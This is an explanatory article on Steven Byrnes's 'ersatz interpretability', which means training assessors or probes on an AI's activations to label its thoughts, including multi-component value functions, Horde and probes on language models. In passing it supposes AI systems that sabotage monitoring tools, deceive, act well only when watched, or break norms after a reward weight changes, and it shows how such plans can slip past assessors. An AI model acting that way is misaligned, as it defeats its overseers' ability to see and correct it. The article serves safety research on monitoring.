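# Ersatz interpretability: labelling an AI system's thoughts with trained assessors

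## What is ersatz interpretability, and how does it differ from real interpretability?

Ersatz interpretability is a way to get information about what is happening inside an artificial intelligence (AI) system without understanding how the system works. Developers choose questions in advance, such as whether the system is currently representing a plan to deceive someone, and train separate models to answer them from the system's internal state. The name comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher (Brain Inspired, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, podcast, October 2022). He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do everything human minds can do. He chose "ersatz" because it means an inferior substitute, though he thinks this substitute is worth having.

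### The blueberry detector

Byrnes's example is a blueberry detector. Suppose a capable AI sees the world through a camera, and its developers want a hint about when it is thinking about blueberries. The AI is a neural network, which consists of very many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers and connected by adjustable numbers that training has set. When a picture comes in, each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and together they make up its internal state at that moment. They probably include a pattern that appears when the AI is thinking about blueberries. That pattern is a learned concept, meaning that it was produced by training rather than written by a programmer. It is unlabelled and may be spread over thousands of units.

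The developers can extract it by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that come with the right answers, called training labels. Here, a simple image classifier that only detects blueberries produces the training labels from the same scene the capable AI receives. Given a picture *x*, the capable AI produces activations *h*(*x*), and the simple classifier produces a training label *y*(*x*), which is 1 for blueberries and 0 for none. A second classifier *g* takes all the activations as input, and training adjusts it until *g*(*h*(*x*)) matches *y*(*x*) as often as possible. This second classifier is the assessor, the capable AI is the observed system, and the assessor's output is a label. An assessor that reads a neural network's activations is also called a probe.

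The assessor should do well when the AI is looking at a bowl of blueberries. Byrnes admits that it may miss blueberries that the AI imagines without seeing them. The training labels come from a simple classifier that has access only to the picture. If the AI recalls blueberries while looking at an empty table during training, the label is 0, so training pushes the assessor towards not reporting them.

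The opposite error can occur when blueberries are in a corner of the picture but the AI is occupied with something else, because the training label will still be 1. The assessor reads all the activations, including those near the camera input that still carry most of the picture, so it can match its training labels by recognising the blueberries in the image independently. It would then score very well but give no information about what the AI was attending to. If most of the blueberries in the training images were on breakfast cereal, the assessor might even be detecting cereal rather than blueberries.

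*The Story So Far*, an essay for lay readers, raises a related worry about a "cat" probe. Researchers who record an AI's activations while it thinks of cats in various contexts will not cover every context, so at best the probe will be biased towards the ones they tried. At worst, the AI has several cat concepts, such as one for biology and another for pets. The essay describes this as a stretch for cats but more likely for ethical reasoning.

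Even so, Byrnes called the detector a strong but imperfect hint and said he would like one such classifier for every word in the dictionary, at minimum. He also pointed to an assessor that many systems already contain. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and it often learns a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring. Byrnes recalled that in the film about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, DeepMind's engineers watched the value function during play to see the program's estimate of its chances of winning. They could use that estimate without understanding why the program chose a particular move.

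### Where the term comes from

The idea predates the name. In an earlier post, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes argues for tracking several kinds of reward separately instead of combining them into one total. In August 2021 he added a note saying that he still thought the idea was important and had come to believe the brain does more or less the same thing.

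The term appears in a comment by Byrnes on Quintin Pope's essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (Pope, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong on 16 December 2021. The essay argued that people can probably build AI systems that perform well and are also much easier to interpret than the systems of the day. Byrnes used "ersatz interpretability" to mean having clues about what a trained model is doing, such as a safe bet that it "thinks there's a curve in the picture". He distinguished this from real interpretability, the ultimate goal of understanding the model from top to bottom, including why and how it does what it does. He was optimistic that the clues would be of some use, even with AI far beyond human ability, and promised to say more in a forthcoming post.

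Byrnes gives his settled definitions in section 9.6 of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), his fifteen-part series on how to make an AI safe if it learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Real interpretability is the ability to look at any part of a model that learned from scratch and understand what it does, why and how. Ersatz interpretability answers only a fixed set of questions chosen in advance.

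He explains the term there through an analogy with the brain. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a much smaller Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns everything from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs evolved reflexes and innate drives such as hunger. Like a researcher examining a trained network, the Steering Subsystem receives a mass of unlabelled signals. The cortex may be working through tax law or algebra, and the Steering Subsystem has no built-in concepts for either.

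The steering circuits receive the output of Thought Assessors, learned predictors that translate the current thought into simple quantities, such as how likely it is to lead to eating. ("Thought" here includes perceptions and memories as well as plans.) A curve detector does the same job for a researcher. Byrnes finds no counterpart to real interpretability in the brain, since nothing in the hypothalamus understands the cortex. If his neuroscience is right, animal motivation has always run on clues alone. That is decent evidence that clues are useful, but weaker evidence about safety, because a hypothalamus has to keep an animal fed and never has to certify that the cortex is harmless.

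### Degree or kind?

Pope rejected this division, arguing that real and ersatz interpretability are points on one spectrum of completeness. In his view, a huge number of factors determine how a model behaves, and a good explanation captures many of them in a form that people can use to predict the model. The blueberry detector is a bad explanation on this view because it captures few of them.

Another participant, bayesian_kitten, asked whether the two might differ in more than degree. They suggested that ersatz interpretability explains the typical case, while real interpretability supports good reasoning even in the worst case, where some atypical wiring leads to a wrong decision. For example, someone who has run a sorting program on ten thousand lists knows that it usually works, but reading and understanding the code can show that it sorts every possible list. If an assessor was right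 on 99.9% of its test examples, its users know only that it usually works.

In reply, Pope compared interpretability to athletic ability, a general factor made up of many correlated components. He counted worst-case reliability as one component, "probably the most important", but he would call it worst-case interpretability and not reserve the word "real" for it.

By then the disagreement was partly about terminology, and Pope had conceded the point that matters most for safety. His idea of a spectrum still has some merit, because a half-finished account of a network's mechanisms gives no guarantee either. The atypical wiring could be in the unexplained half. Only a nearly complete account gives guarantees, and that is what Byrnes's definition calls real interpretability. Adding more assessors does not obviously lead to such an account. A hundred thousand of them, one for each word in a large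 dictionary, would answer many more questions, but each answer would still depend on whichever examples somebody had collected.

Interpretability can also be useful without providing a guarantee. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's call for research proposals, considers a model that behaves well in training only because people are watching. It argues that a reasonably complete account of the model's thinking would expose this before deployment, and that even a partial understanding could resolve much of the disagreement about how models will behave in new conditions.

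### Is real interpretability within reach?

Byrnes's case for ersatz interpretability depends on his doubt that real interpretability will arrive. In the thread, he said he was worried that progress on it would stall, and gave the physicist Ed Witten as an example. Witten thinks about string theory using concepts that Byrnes expects never to understand, beyond a vague sense that one relates to another, which relates to axions (a hypothetical particle). An AI more capable than Witten would presumably have many more such concepts. Ten months later, on the Brain Inspired podcast, Byrnes said he would love a full view of an AGI's thoughts but was pessimistic about getting one.

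In 2026 he expanded on this doubt in a passage for people who treat interpretability as a silver bullet, which he describes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his summary of that year's revisions. He argues that some entries in an AI's model of the world may defy description, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a charismatic salesperson effective. Even if careful study could explain any single entry, there would be millions to study. The AI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to analyse it again, and a less careful firm that never paused would overtake them. The first objection is about whether understanding is possible, but the others are about time and money and would apply even if every concept could in principle be explained.

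Pope proposed a drastic answer to the Witten problem. If an AI has a concept that people cannot grasp, a person could learn the intuition from the AI's own representation by having the relevant activations fed into their brain. This would require a channel with more bandwidth than the eyes, either the peripheral nervous system or, at more risk, a direct brain implant. He suggested this as an idea to explore and reported no experiment. Taken at face value, it helps with strange concepts but does little to address the millions of them.

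*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* makes a better argument, based on early brain research. Pope recounts that James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1953 that current through certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding, and that Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963. The essay compares such research to studying alien AIs with 1960s technology, at most ten electrodes in each machine, and no way to pause or copy anything, which most people would expect to fail. Pope reasons that because evolution did not select for legible brains, engineers who try to make AIs legible should be able to do better.

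Another reader of the essay objected that brains must survive knocks and parasites, so they need redundancy, which is why a crude electrode works on them. Training, by contrast, might compress a network into something like the shortest possible program, which nobody can read. Pope replied that training often adds random noise to a network's internals, disturbing them more often than knocks disturb a brain, and that the parts of a network have to stay legible to one another in order to learn together. A different reader thought the reward-centre example supported the opposite conclusion, because those regions only almost match a human concept, and with a superhuman AI the gap could be disastrous. That objection seems harder to answer, because finding a place in the brain that responds like reward is itself closer to a blueberry detector than to real interpretability.

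The disagreement has since moved from a comment thread to the heads of companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him there was a real chance of developing something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) replied a month later that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blamed a flawed assumption underlying the field. That summer, Potts (2025) defended the field against such dismissals in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, pointing to a fast-growing number of successes.

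An assessor that predicts reward avoids part of this dispute, because it can label a thought about string theory as promising or hopeless even if nobody understands the physics. But it cannot identify Witten's concept itself, since nobody but Witten could say which training examples contain it.

### Neither an output monitor nor an account of mechanisms

Many safety checks on AI systems read only what comes out. A second model might scan a chatbot's replies for dangerous instructions, or go through the reasoning that the chatbot writes down before it answers. Such a monitor can catch an AI that mentions blueberries. It has nothing to go on if the AI represents blueberries and writes about the weather. An assessor takes the activations as its input, so in principle it can pick up what the output leaves out, and this is the main reason to want one for a question like deception. (The simple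 image classifier in Byrnes's example is not an assessor either, because it looks at the scene and never at the AI's internal state.)

Reading a network's internal activity falls far short of explaining how the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which starts from a network's components and works out what each one does, from methods that start with a human concept and look for where the network represents it. Probes, which are in the second group, detect patterns that correlate with the concept, but the network may not use those patterns for anything.

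In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to trace causes through the network's mechanism and to be open to refutation. A bare label does not meet that standard. They also state a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", roughly the conjecture that what networks have learned is the sort of thing people can come to understand, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it holds. Witten's concepts are a test case for that principle, but a blueberry detector can work whether or not the principle is true.

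To find out whether a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to interfere with that pattern. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study described in Pope's essay, identified units in a language model that were linked to a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Turning those units down made the model less likely to give the right answer, and editing the numbers associated with them could make it answer London. The blueberry detector would need the same test. If the developers erased the pattern it relies on and the AI still picked blueberries as before, the assessor would have been tracking something the AI did not need.

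## How do assessors work in the brain-like design that the term comes from?

In Byrnes's model, the brain acts on its assessors' outputs, whereas the AI in the blueberry example would run just as well without its detector. Anyone who built an AI on Byrnes's model would therefore get many of the labels with almost no extra work. Byrnes set out the model in 2022 and has revised it several times since, most recently in January 2026.

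### From a thought to a decision

In one of Byrnes's examples, a person who is downstairs and feeling cold thinks of going upstairs to put on a warm sweater. Byrnes calls the part of the brain that produced this thought the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. The senses limit which thoughts it can produce. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but cannot believe they are doing it. Within those limits, the cortex could have produced a memory, a tune or a different plan, and a lifetime of trial and error has shaped which thoughts tend to appear.

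The Thought Assessors then score the thought. Byrnes supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and other regions beneath the cortex. Each predicts one signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or a release of the stress hormone cortisol, and can use any activity in the cortex that improves its prediction, including memories and plans. For example, Byrnes can summon a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. The neurons that represent the kittens normally help him recognise and reason about kittens, but the assessor for crying has learned that activity in these neurons tends to come before tears. A probe on a neural network likewise reads activations that the network computed for some other purpose.

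The Steering Subsystem combines the scores with information it gets directly, such as pain and hunger. The result is a valence, Byrnes's word for how good or bad the thought is overall. A thought with positive valence stays active and can start to move muscles, so the person heads for the stairs. If the valence is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

One assessor predicts the valence itself, and the steering circuits usually adopt its prediction but can override it. Byrnes uses this override to explain why salt-starved rats sought out a salty taste that experience had taught them to avoid. The valence assessor still predicted something bad, but a different assessor predicted salt, and a hardwired rule makes salt good for an animal that lacks it.

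The brain needs this arrangement because the cortex learns from scratch. As *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* explains, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The mouse's cortex may well learn to recognise that shape, but the genome doesn't determine which neurons will represent it, so it cannot wire them to the circuit for running away. Evolution instead produced a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem that detects such shapes. A hardwired detector like this works for birds, but could not recognise concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

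An assessor avoids the problem because the genome specifies which signal corrects its output. That signal determines what the output means, and the assessor then learns which neurons predict the signal. The blueberry detector likewise gets its meaning from its training labels.

### How the predictions get corrected

The walk upstairs takes about thirty seconds, and the reward comes only when the sweater is on. For most of the walk, the steering circuits get no evidence about whether the plan is working. Byrnes proposes that they copy the assessor's guess and send it back as the correct answer. Because the guess and the correction match, the assessor doesn't change and the motivation stays steady. When the sweater goes on, innate circuits for warmth and touch supply a real signal, and any difference between that signal and the guess is used to adjust the assessor.

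Byrnes notes that this circuit is a close relative of temporal-difference learning, the standard method by which a reinforcement learner builds a value function. After each step, the learner updates its estimate as follows:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* + γ*V*′ − *V*)

*V* is the estimated value of the situation the learner has just left, *r* is the reward it received on the way, and *V*′ is the estimated value of the situation it has reached. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose *V* is 0.2, no reward arrives, *V*′ is 0.8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Then *r* + γ*V*′ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.52 more than *V*. Because α is 0.5, *V* rises by half of that difference, from 0.2 to 0.46.

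The estimate has more than doubled although no reward has arrived, because the step led somewhere that already looked promising. If the same step happens again and *V*′ stays at 0.8, *V* rises to 0.59 and then keeps approaching 0.72. In the simplest version, a reward's effect on the estimates reaches one step further back each time the learner repeats the sequence. Byrnes thinks the brain has a shortcut, since the idea of the sweater stays in mind for the whole walk and one correction at the end can apply to that idea directly.

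The textbook rule estimates the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes suspects the brain does something closer to predicting the next real signal, whenever it comes. He observes that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. In a game like Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two versions give the same answer. He doubts the choice matters much, and the textbook version is easier to calculate with.

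More importantly for anyone reading the labels, the assessors learn from the real signal. To a first approximation, they credit it to whatever thought is active when it arrives, and that thought may not be the cause. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but was coming down with the flu.

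Assessors also learn from experience and hardly at all from secondhand information. Byrnes is sure that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he has never taken it, and the idea of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent despite the neuroscience papers he has read. An AI built this way could likewise have read that a certain plan ends in disaster while its harm assessor scored the plan near zero, because the score would reflect the AI's experience, which may differ from what it knows.

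An assessor is also limited by its inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they do not learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea may receive signals about taste but not sound. Restricting inputs this way speeds up learning if the designer has guessed correctly which ones carry the useful information, but training cannot make up for useful inputs that were left out.

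### How well supported is the neuroscience?

Byrnes presents the model as his current belief, without claiming that neuroscientists agree, and says he has no decisive proof. Part of his case is introspective. People salivate before food arrives, but they cannot salivate at will as they can move a thumb. That fits a predictor that learns from its own teaching signal and not from the person's goals. He also points to anatomy. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) studied two small groups of neurons in the amygdala, a region that Byrnes thinks contains many assessors. The groups became active in very different circumstances and connected to different cells downstream. This is what the theory predicts, but two groups are a small sample for a theory that needs hundreds.

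The most disputed premise is that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes expects agreement from computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, and from Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who divide the brain into old and new parts. He expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and from Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science, who think evolution built much specialised knowledge into the cortex. If they are right, evolution could have wired some of that knowledge straight to the steering circuits, and the brain would need learned translators less.

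The engineering proposal can still be used in that case. Byrnes points out that it works for any reinforcement learner whose value function has several components, whether or not the learner resembles a brain.

### One value function for each kind of reward

*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* starts from the fact that an ordinary value function gives almost no information about a thought. Suppose an AI is considering a change to how it thinks. The value function gives a high number whether the change is a harmless improvement or part of a plan to sabotage the monitoring tools used by the AI's developers.

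The reward behind that number usually has several parts, though. A brain rewards eating when hungry and also rewards being liked, and an AI's developers might reward curiosity, following norms and being helpful. Under Byrnes's proposal, the AI learns a separate value for each part, using the same rule:

*V*ᵢ ← *V*ᵢ + α(*r*ᵢ + γ*V*ᵢ′ − *V*ᵢ)

Here *i* stands for one kind of reward. The AI still needs a single number to decide which of two plans is better, but it can add up the components when it makes that decision. The part of the system that learns which thoughts to propose also needs a single number, so it still learns from the total. The AI's behaviour doesn't change at this stage.

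People can use the separate values to see why a thought is attractive even when they can't tell what it is about. An AI might favour an obscure mental habit because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with finding bugs, which eventually pleases a user. Each update passes value back along that chain without mixing the components, so the habit ends up with a high helpfulness value and its curiosity value stays low. The value passed back shrinks with distance. With γ at 0.9 and no rewards in between, a thought with a helpfulness value of 1 gives a thought ten steps earlier a value of only about 0.35.

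Byrnes guessed in 2021 that all this would need a few percent more computing. Replacing one value output with twenty would enlarge only the last layer of a typical network, which holds a small fraction of its connections. He expected that learning a separate set of habits for each kind of reward would take several times as much computing as an ordinary system, and he thought it would add little safety.

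Seeing the components only partly solves the sabotage problem. A high helpfulness value means that similar thoughts have led to rewards for helpfulness. If disabling a monitor once helped the AI finish its work faster, and the developers rewarded the work without noticing the sabotage, a plan for sabotage could have a high helpfulness value too. The label identifies the reward that makes the thought attractive, but the developers still have to find out what the thought is.

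### Changing the weights

The other purpose of separate values is to give developers control. They can multiply each component by a weight before adding up the results, and can change the weights at any time. Suppose an AI considers a thought with the following values and keeps any thought whose total is above zero.

| Component | Predicted value | Contribution with the norm weight at 2 | Contribution with the norm weight at 6 |
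|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity (weight 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Norm-following | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Helpfulness (weight 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.7 | −0.1 |

With the original weights, the AI keeps the thought even though it expects to break a norm. When the developers raise the norm weight to 6, without changing the assessors or retraining anything, the total falls below zero and the AI drops the thought. Any norm weight above 5.5 would have the same effect.

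Byrnes thinks the brain does this all the time. When someone has nausea, even planning to eat cake becomes mildly unpleasant, because the steering circuits now rate a plan lower if it is predicted to lead to eating.

To show what happens without separate values, he imagines an alien who deletes the reward that a person gets from being admired. The person tells a joke and everyone laughs, but the person gets no pleasure from it. After this happens a few times, the person stops telling jokes. Giving up football takes much longer, because the person became a fan to fit in with friends without realizing it, so the lost reward affects that habit only indirectly. An AI with a single value function would be equally slow to change after its developers corrected a mistake in the reward. With separate values, they could set one weight to zero, and every plan would immediately lose that part of its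 appeal. The habit of proposing such plans would take longer to fade, so watching football would still come to mind, but it would no longer seem worth doing.

A reader of the post objected that slow adjustment is a problem only for systems that learn without a model of the world. A system that plans ahead would foresee that admiration no longer brings reward and would change course immediately. Psychologists test mice for this difference by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse that plans can switch routes without first reaching the end several times. Byrnes did not fully agree, because he thinks "model-based" covers many different designs. The objection holds for a system that can plan all the way to the reward. Most plans are too long for that, and a system that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on its value function will still use the old values.

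### When the components stop adding up

The weighted component values add up to the true total value only under certain conditions. One is that the developers combine the component rewards by weighting and adding them. The expected value of a weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of the expected values, so the total value is then the weighted sum of the component values.

Byrnes suggested in 2021 that an AI could judge a plan by its lowest-scoring component, so that it acts only when every part of the reward supports the plan. In his later series he called simple addition probably a bad idea for safety scores, since an astronomically high score on one could outweigh a catastrophe on all the others. But the lowest predicted score may not match any possible outcome, even when each assessor's prediction is correct. Suppose a plan has two equally likely outcomes. In one, the AI is helpful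 but breaks a norm, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0 for norm-following. In the other, it respects the norm but helps nobody, scoring 0 and 1. Each assessor correctly predicts an average of 0.5, so the plan looks acceptable on both counts, even though the lowest score in either outcome is 0.

The other condition is that the AI keeps behaving as it did when the assessors were trained. A value predicts what will follow if the AI keeps choosing in a particular way (its "policy", in reinforcement learning). New weights change the choices, so the old predictions may be wrong.

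For example, an AI might run errands in a research institute and often be sent to the archive. There it can browse old notebooks, which is worth 1.0 for curiosity and breaks no norm, or copy a scientist's unpublished data into its report, which is worth 0.5 for helpfulness and −0.4 for norm-following. With all weights at 1, browsing scores 1.0 and copying scores 0.1, so the AI always browses. The norm assessor therefore learns that going to the archive has a value of 0.

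The developers then decide that the AI wastes too much time and set the curiosity weight to zero. Browsing now scores 0 and copying still scores 0.1, so the AI copies the data. The correct norm value for the trip is now −0.4 (ignoring the discount), but the norm assessor continues to give it a 0 until it has been trained on some of the new behaviour. Changing the curiosity weight has therefore made the norm prediction wrong. The opposite error can also occur. If the developers raise the norm weight, the AI may reject a harmless errand because it used to misbehave at the end of it.

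A related problem can arise even when the weights never change. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a system in which several learners each estimate the value of every available action for their own kind of reward, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. Under the Sarsa learning rule, each learner updates its estimates from the action that the whole system takes next, and the system arrives at the best policy. Under Q-learning, each learner assumes that the next action will be the best one for its own reward. Its estimates are then too optimistic, because they assume that it will make all the later decisions, and the system as a whole behaves worse. A curiosity value learned by Q-learning would show how interesting the future could be if every later action were chosen to satisfy curiosity, which may be far from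 what the AI is going to do.

### Value functions for signals other than reward

Rewards cover only a few of the questions developers might ask. Byrnes credits the idea of predicting other signals in the same way to earlier work, especially a robot-learning system called Horde, and he compares his Thought Assessors to Horde's value functions.

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, noticed that the mathematics of value functions can answer many questions that have nothing to do with reward. Their general value function has four settings:

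- a policy, which says how the robot is to behave for the purposes of the question;
- a signal to add up at each step, in place of the reward;
- a rule for when to stop counting;
- a final amount to add when the counting stops.

In a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a value function can predict how many moves remain if its signal is 1 for every move and the total stops at the end of the game with nothing added. This prediction doesn't use the player's reward.

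Sutton and colleagues assigned each question to a separate small learner, which they called a demon, and ran the demons on a wheeled robot full of sensors. One demon predicted how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward. It counted steps of about thirty milliseconds and stopped counting when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. During training the robot also reversed and rested, so the demon had to learn from the stretches when the robot happened to be driving forward, but its predictions were accurate. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. It learned this on carpet, then adjusted when the experimenters lifted the robot into the air and later put it on a wooden floor.

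Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons in real time on laptop computers. In a separate test, eight demons each learned how to move the robot to maximise a different sensor reading, all from the same 100,000 steps of random spinning. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in parallel took only about four times as long as learning one.

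Horde is good evidence that a machine can maintain many predictions at once, but weaker evidence that it can read thoughts. The demons worked from sensor readings, and the robot had no plans or memories to interpret. They also got their corrections without human help, because the robot eventually hit the wall or came to a stop. Sutton and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a prediction counts as accurate to the extent that it matches what later happens to the signal. No sensor registers deception, so an assessor for deception needs another source of correct answers.

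The choice of policy also affects how developers should read the output. The obstacle demon predicts what would happen if the robot kept driving forward, so its prediction can be accurate even while the robot is reversing. To learn what an AI is about to do, developers need predictions based on the policy it is actually following.

Readers of Byrnes's 2021 post told him about other precedents. One was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It had extra outputs that predicted various things about the game, which its developers used mostly for diagnosis. Another was work on successor features, in which a system predicts how much of each feature its future will contain, so changing the weights on the features immediately changes the values. A commenter considered this the closest match to Byrnes's proposal, specifically to the part about changing the weights.

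### An assessor for every word in the dictionary

The brain's assessors predict things that matter to an animal, such as salt and goosebumps. An AI's developers can choose what its assessors predict, and Byrnes groups the candidates by purpose. Safety assessors would estimate whether a thought involves being helpful, avoids deceiving anyone, avoids tampering with the AI's own learning process, or is something an ethical person might plausibly do. Task assessors would estimate whether the thought will lead to what the developers built the AI for, such as a better solar panel. Byrnes is not sure these are necessary, because an AI motivated to be helpful would work on the solar panel anyway. Both groups would feed into the AI's reward, which gives the AI an incentive to find thoughts that score well, whether or not the scores are accurate.

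The interpretability assessors would have no such influence, because the AI would not use their outputs. Programmers would use them for debugging, testing and monitoring. Byrnes would like a classifier for every word in the dictionary, 30,000 in all, from AARDVARK to ZOOPLANKTON. Each would detect whether the current thought relates to its word. He mentions that more could come from Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of concepts labelled by people.

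He was unsure how much computing this would take, but hoped that even ten million assessors might add only 1% to the AI's total. We can make a rough estimate for the simplest kind, a linear assessor, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If it reads 10,000 activations, it needs about 20,000 operations, one multiplication and one addition for each. A dictionary of 30,000 assessors would then need 6 × 10⁸ operations. A large neural network that uses 10¹¹ of its parameters on each pass needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹, so the dictionary would add about 0.3%.

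Ten million assessors of the same kind would need 2 × 10¹¹ operations, as many as the network itself, and so would double the total computation. To keep the increase within 1%, the developers could use only about 100,000. The 0.3% figure also applies only if each assessor reads activations from one place in the network. If the 10,000 activations come from one layer and the network has a hundred similar layers, assessors that read all the layers would add 30%. More elaborate assessors would need still more computation, and they may be necessary. Byrnes thinks that the brain's valence assessor has orders of magnitude more neurons than its salivation assessor and is far more accurate as a result.

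Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Almost none of the 30,000 words relate to any given thought, so if each assessor wrongly reports its word 1% of the time, the programmers will see about 300 wrong labels per thought. If a thought involves 20 words and the assessors detect all of them, only 20 of the roughly 320 labels will be correct. To reduce the wrong labels to 20, the assessors would need a false-positive rate below 0.07%.

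Watching a single word is easier, but still produces many false alarms. An AI that has one thought per second has 86,400 thoughts a day, so an assessor for POISON with a 1% error rate would raise more than 800 false alarms daily. Programmers investigating a known failure can tolerate this better than those waiting for an alarm, because they can check which words scored unusually high just before the failure.

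Even a perfect list would not show how the words fit together. POISON, COFFEE and SUPERVISOR would appear if the AI planned to poison its supervisor's coffee, but also if it had noticed someone else planning to do so and wanted to raise the alarm. Some of the safety assessors cover whole plans for this reason, but labelled examples are much harder to find for plans than for single words. For the word assessors, Byrnes suggests simply having the AI watch videos that people have labelled. He presents the dictionary as a first attempt, and he expected readers who know machine learning to think of much better versions immediately, perhaps using language models.

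## How is an assessor trained and checked on a language model?

Byrnes's dictionary of assessors is still a proposal, but training a single assessor, or probe, on a language model is now routine. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, so a message of 100 tokens produces about 65 million of these numbers, called activations. To train a probe, researchers must choose which activations to use and how to turn them into one score.

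### The first probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to identify the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. They called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because taking a reading left the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time, and the error rate fell at almost every step, to 31% for a probe near the end. Researchers who study language had published similar classifiers a year before this paper.

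A layer computes everything from its input, so it cannot add information about the picture. Instead, the layers gradually rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as computer code, which contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could find the lion in it quickly. A simple probe's accuracy therefore measures how easy the information is to extract, and a low score does not mean that the information is missing.

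McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess solely by playing against itself. Their design is almost exactly that of Byrnes's blueberry detector. Some training labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose handwritten rules score positions on concepts such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote code to label 116 more concepts, including forks and pins. They ran AlphaZero's network on positions from 100,000 recorded games and trained a linear probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers. They repeated this for many versions of the network saved throughout training.

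The researchers measured accuracy by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, *r*² was very low early in AlphaZero's training, but from 64,000 training steps onwards it was above 0.75 after ten layers. Some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to predict at an early layer and much harder in later layers, so looking only at the last layer would have missed them.

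In all twelve of the largest errors where the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such a capture because a separate part of the program looks ahead, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little itself. The probe had probably picked up the network's own evaluation, so a mismatch between a probe and its training labels doesn't always mean the probe is wrong.

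### Choosing a question and collecting examples

Chess concepts come with code that defines them, but for a language model, researchers have to find a question precise enough that someone could answer it for every example. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked whether a prompt to Google's model seeks help with a cyberattack. People can check the answers to both questions by reading the text, but they can't check whether the model is lying that way.

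The positive and negative examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training examples, and found that a few words in its first attempts were enough to tell the two kinds apart. They then had it invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated every message for stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 and those it was unsure how to rate. Finally, they removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

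This produces clean training labels, but the probe never trains on borderline cases. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test data in the same way, so their results don't show how the probe handles such cases. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without these, a probe could score well just by detecting that a request is about cybersecurity.

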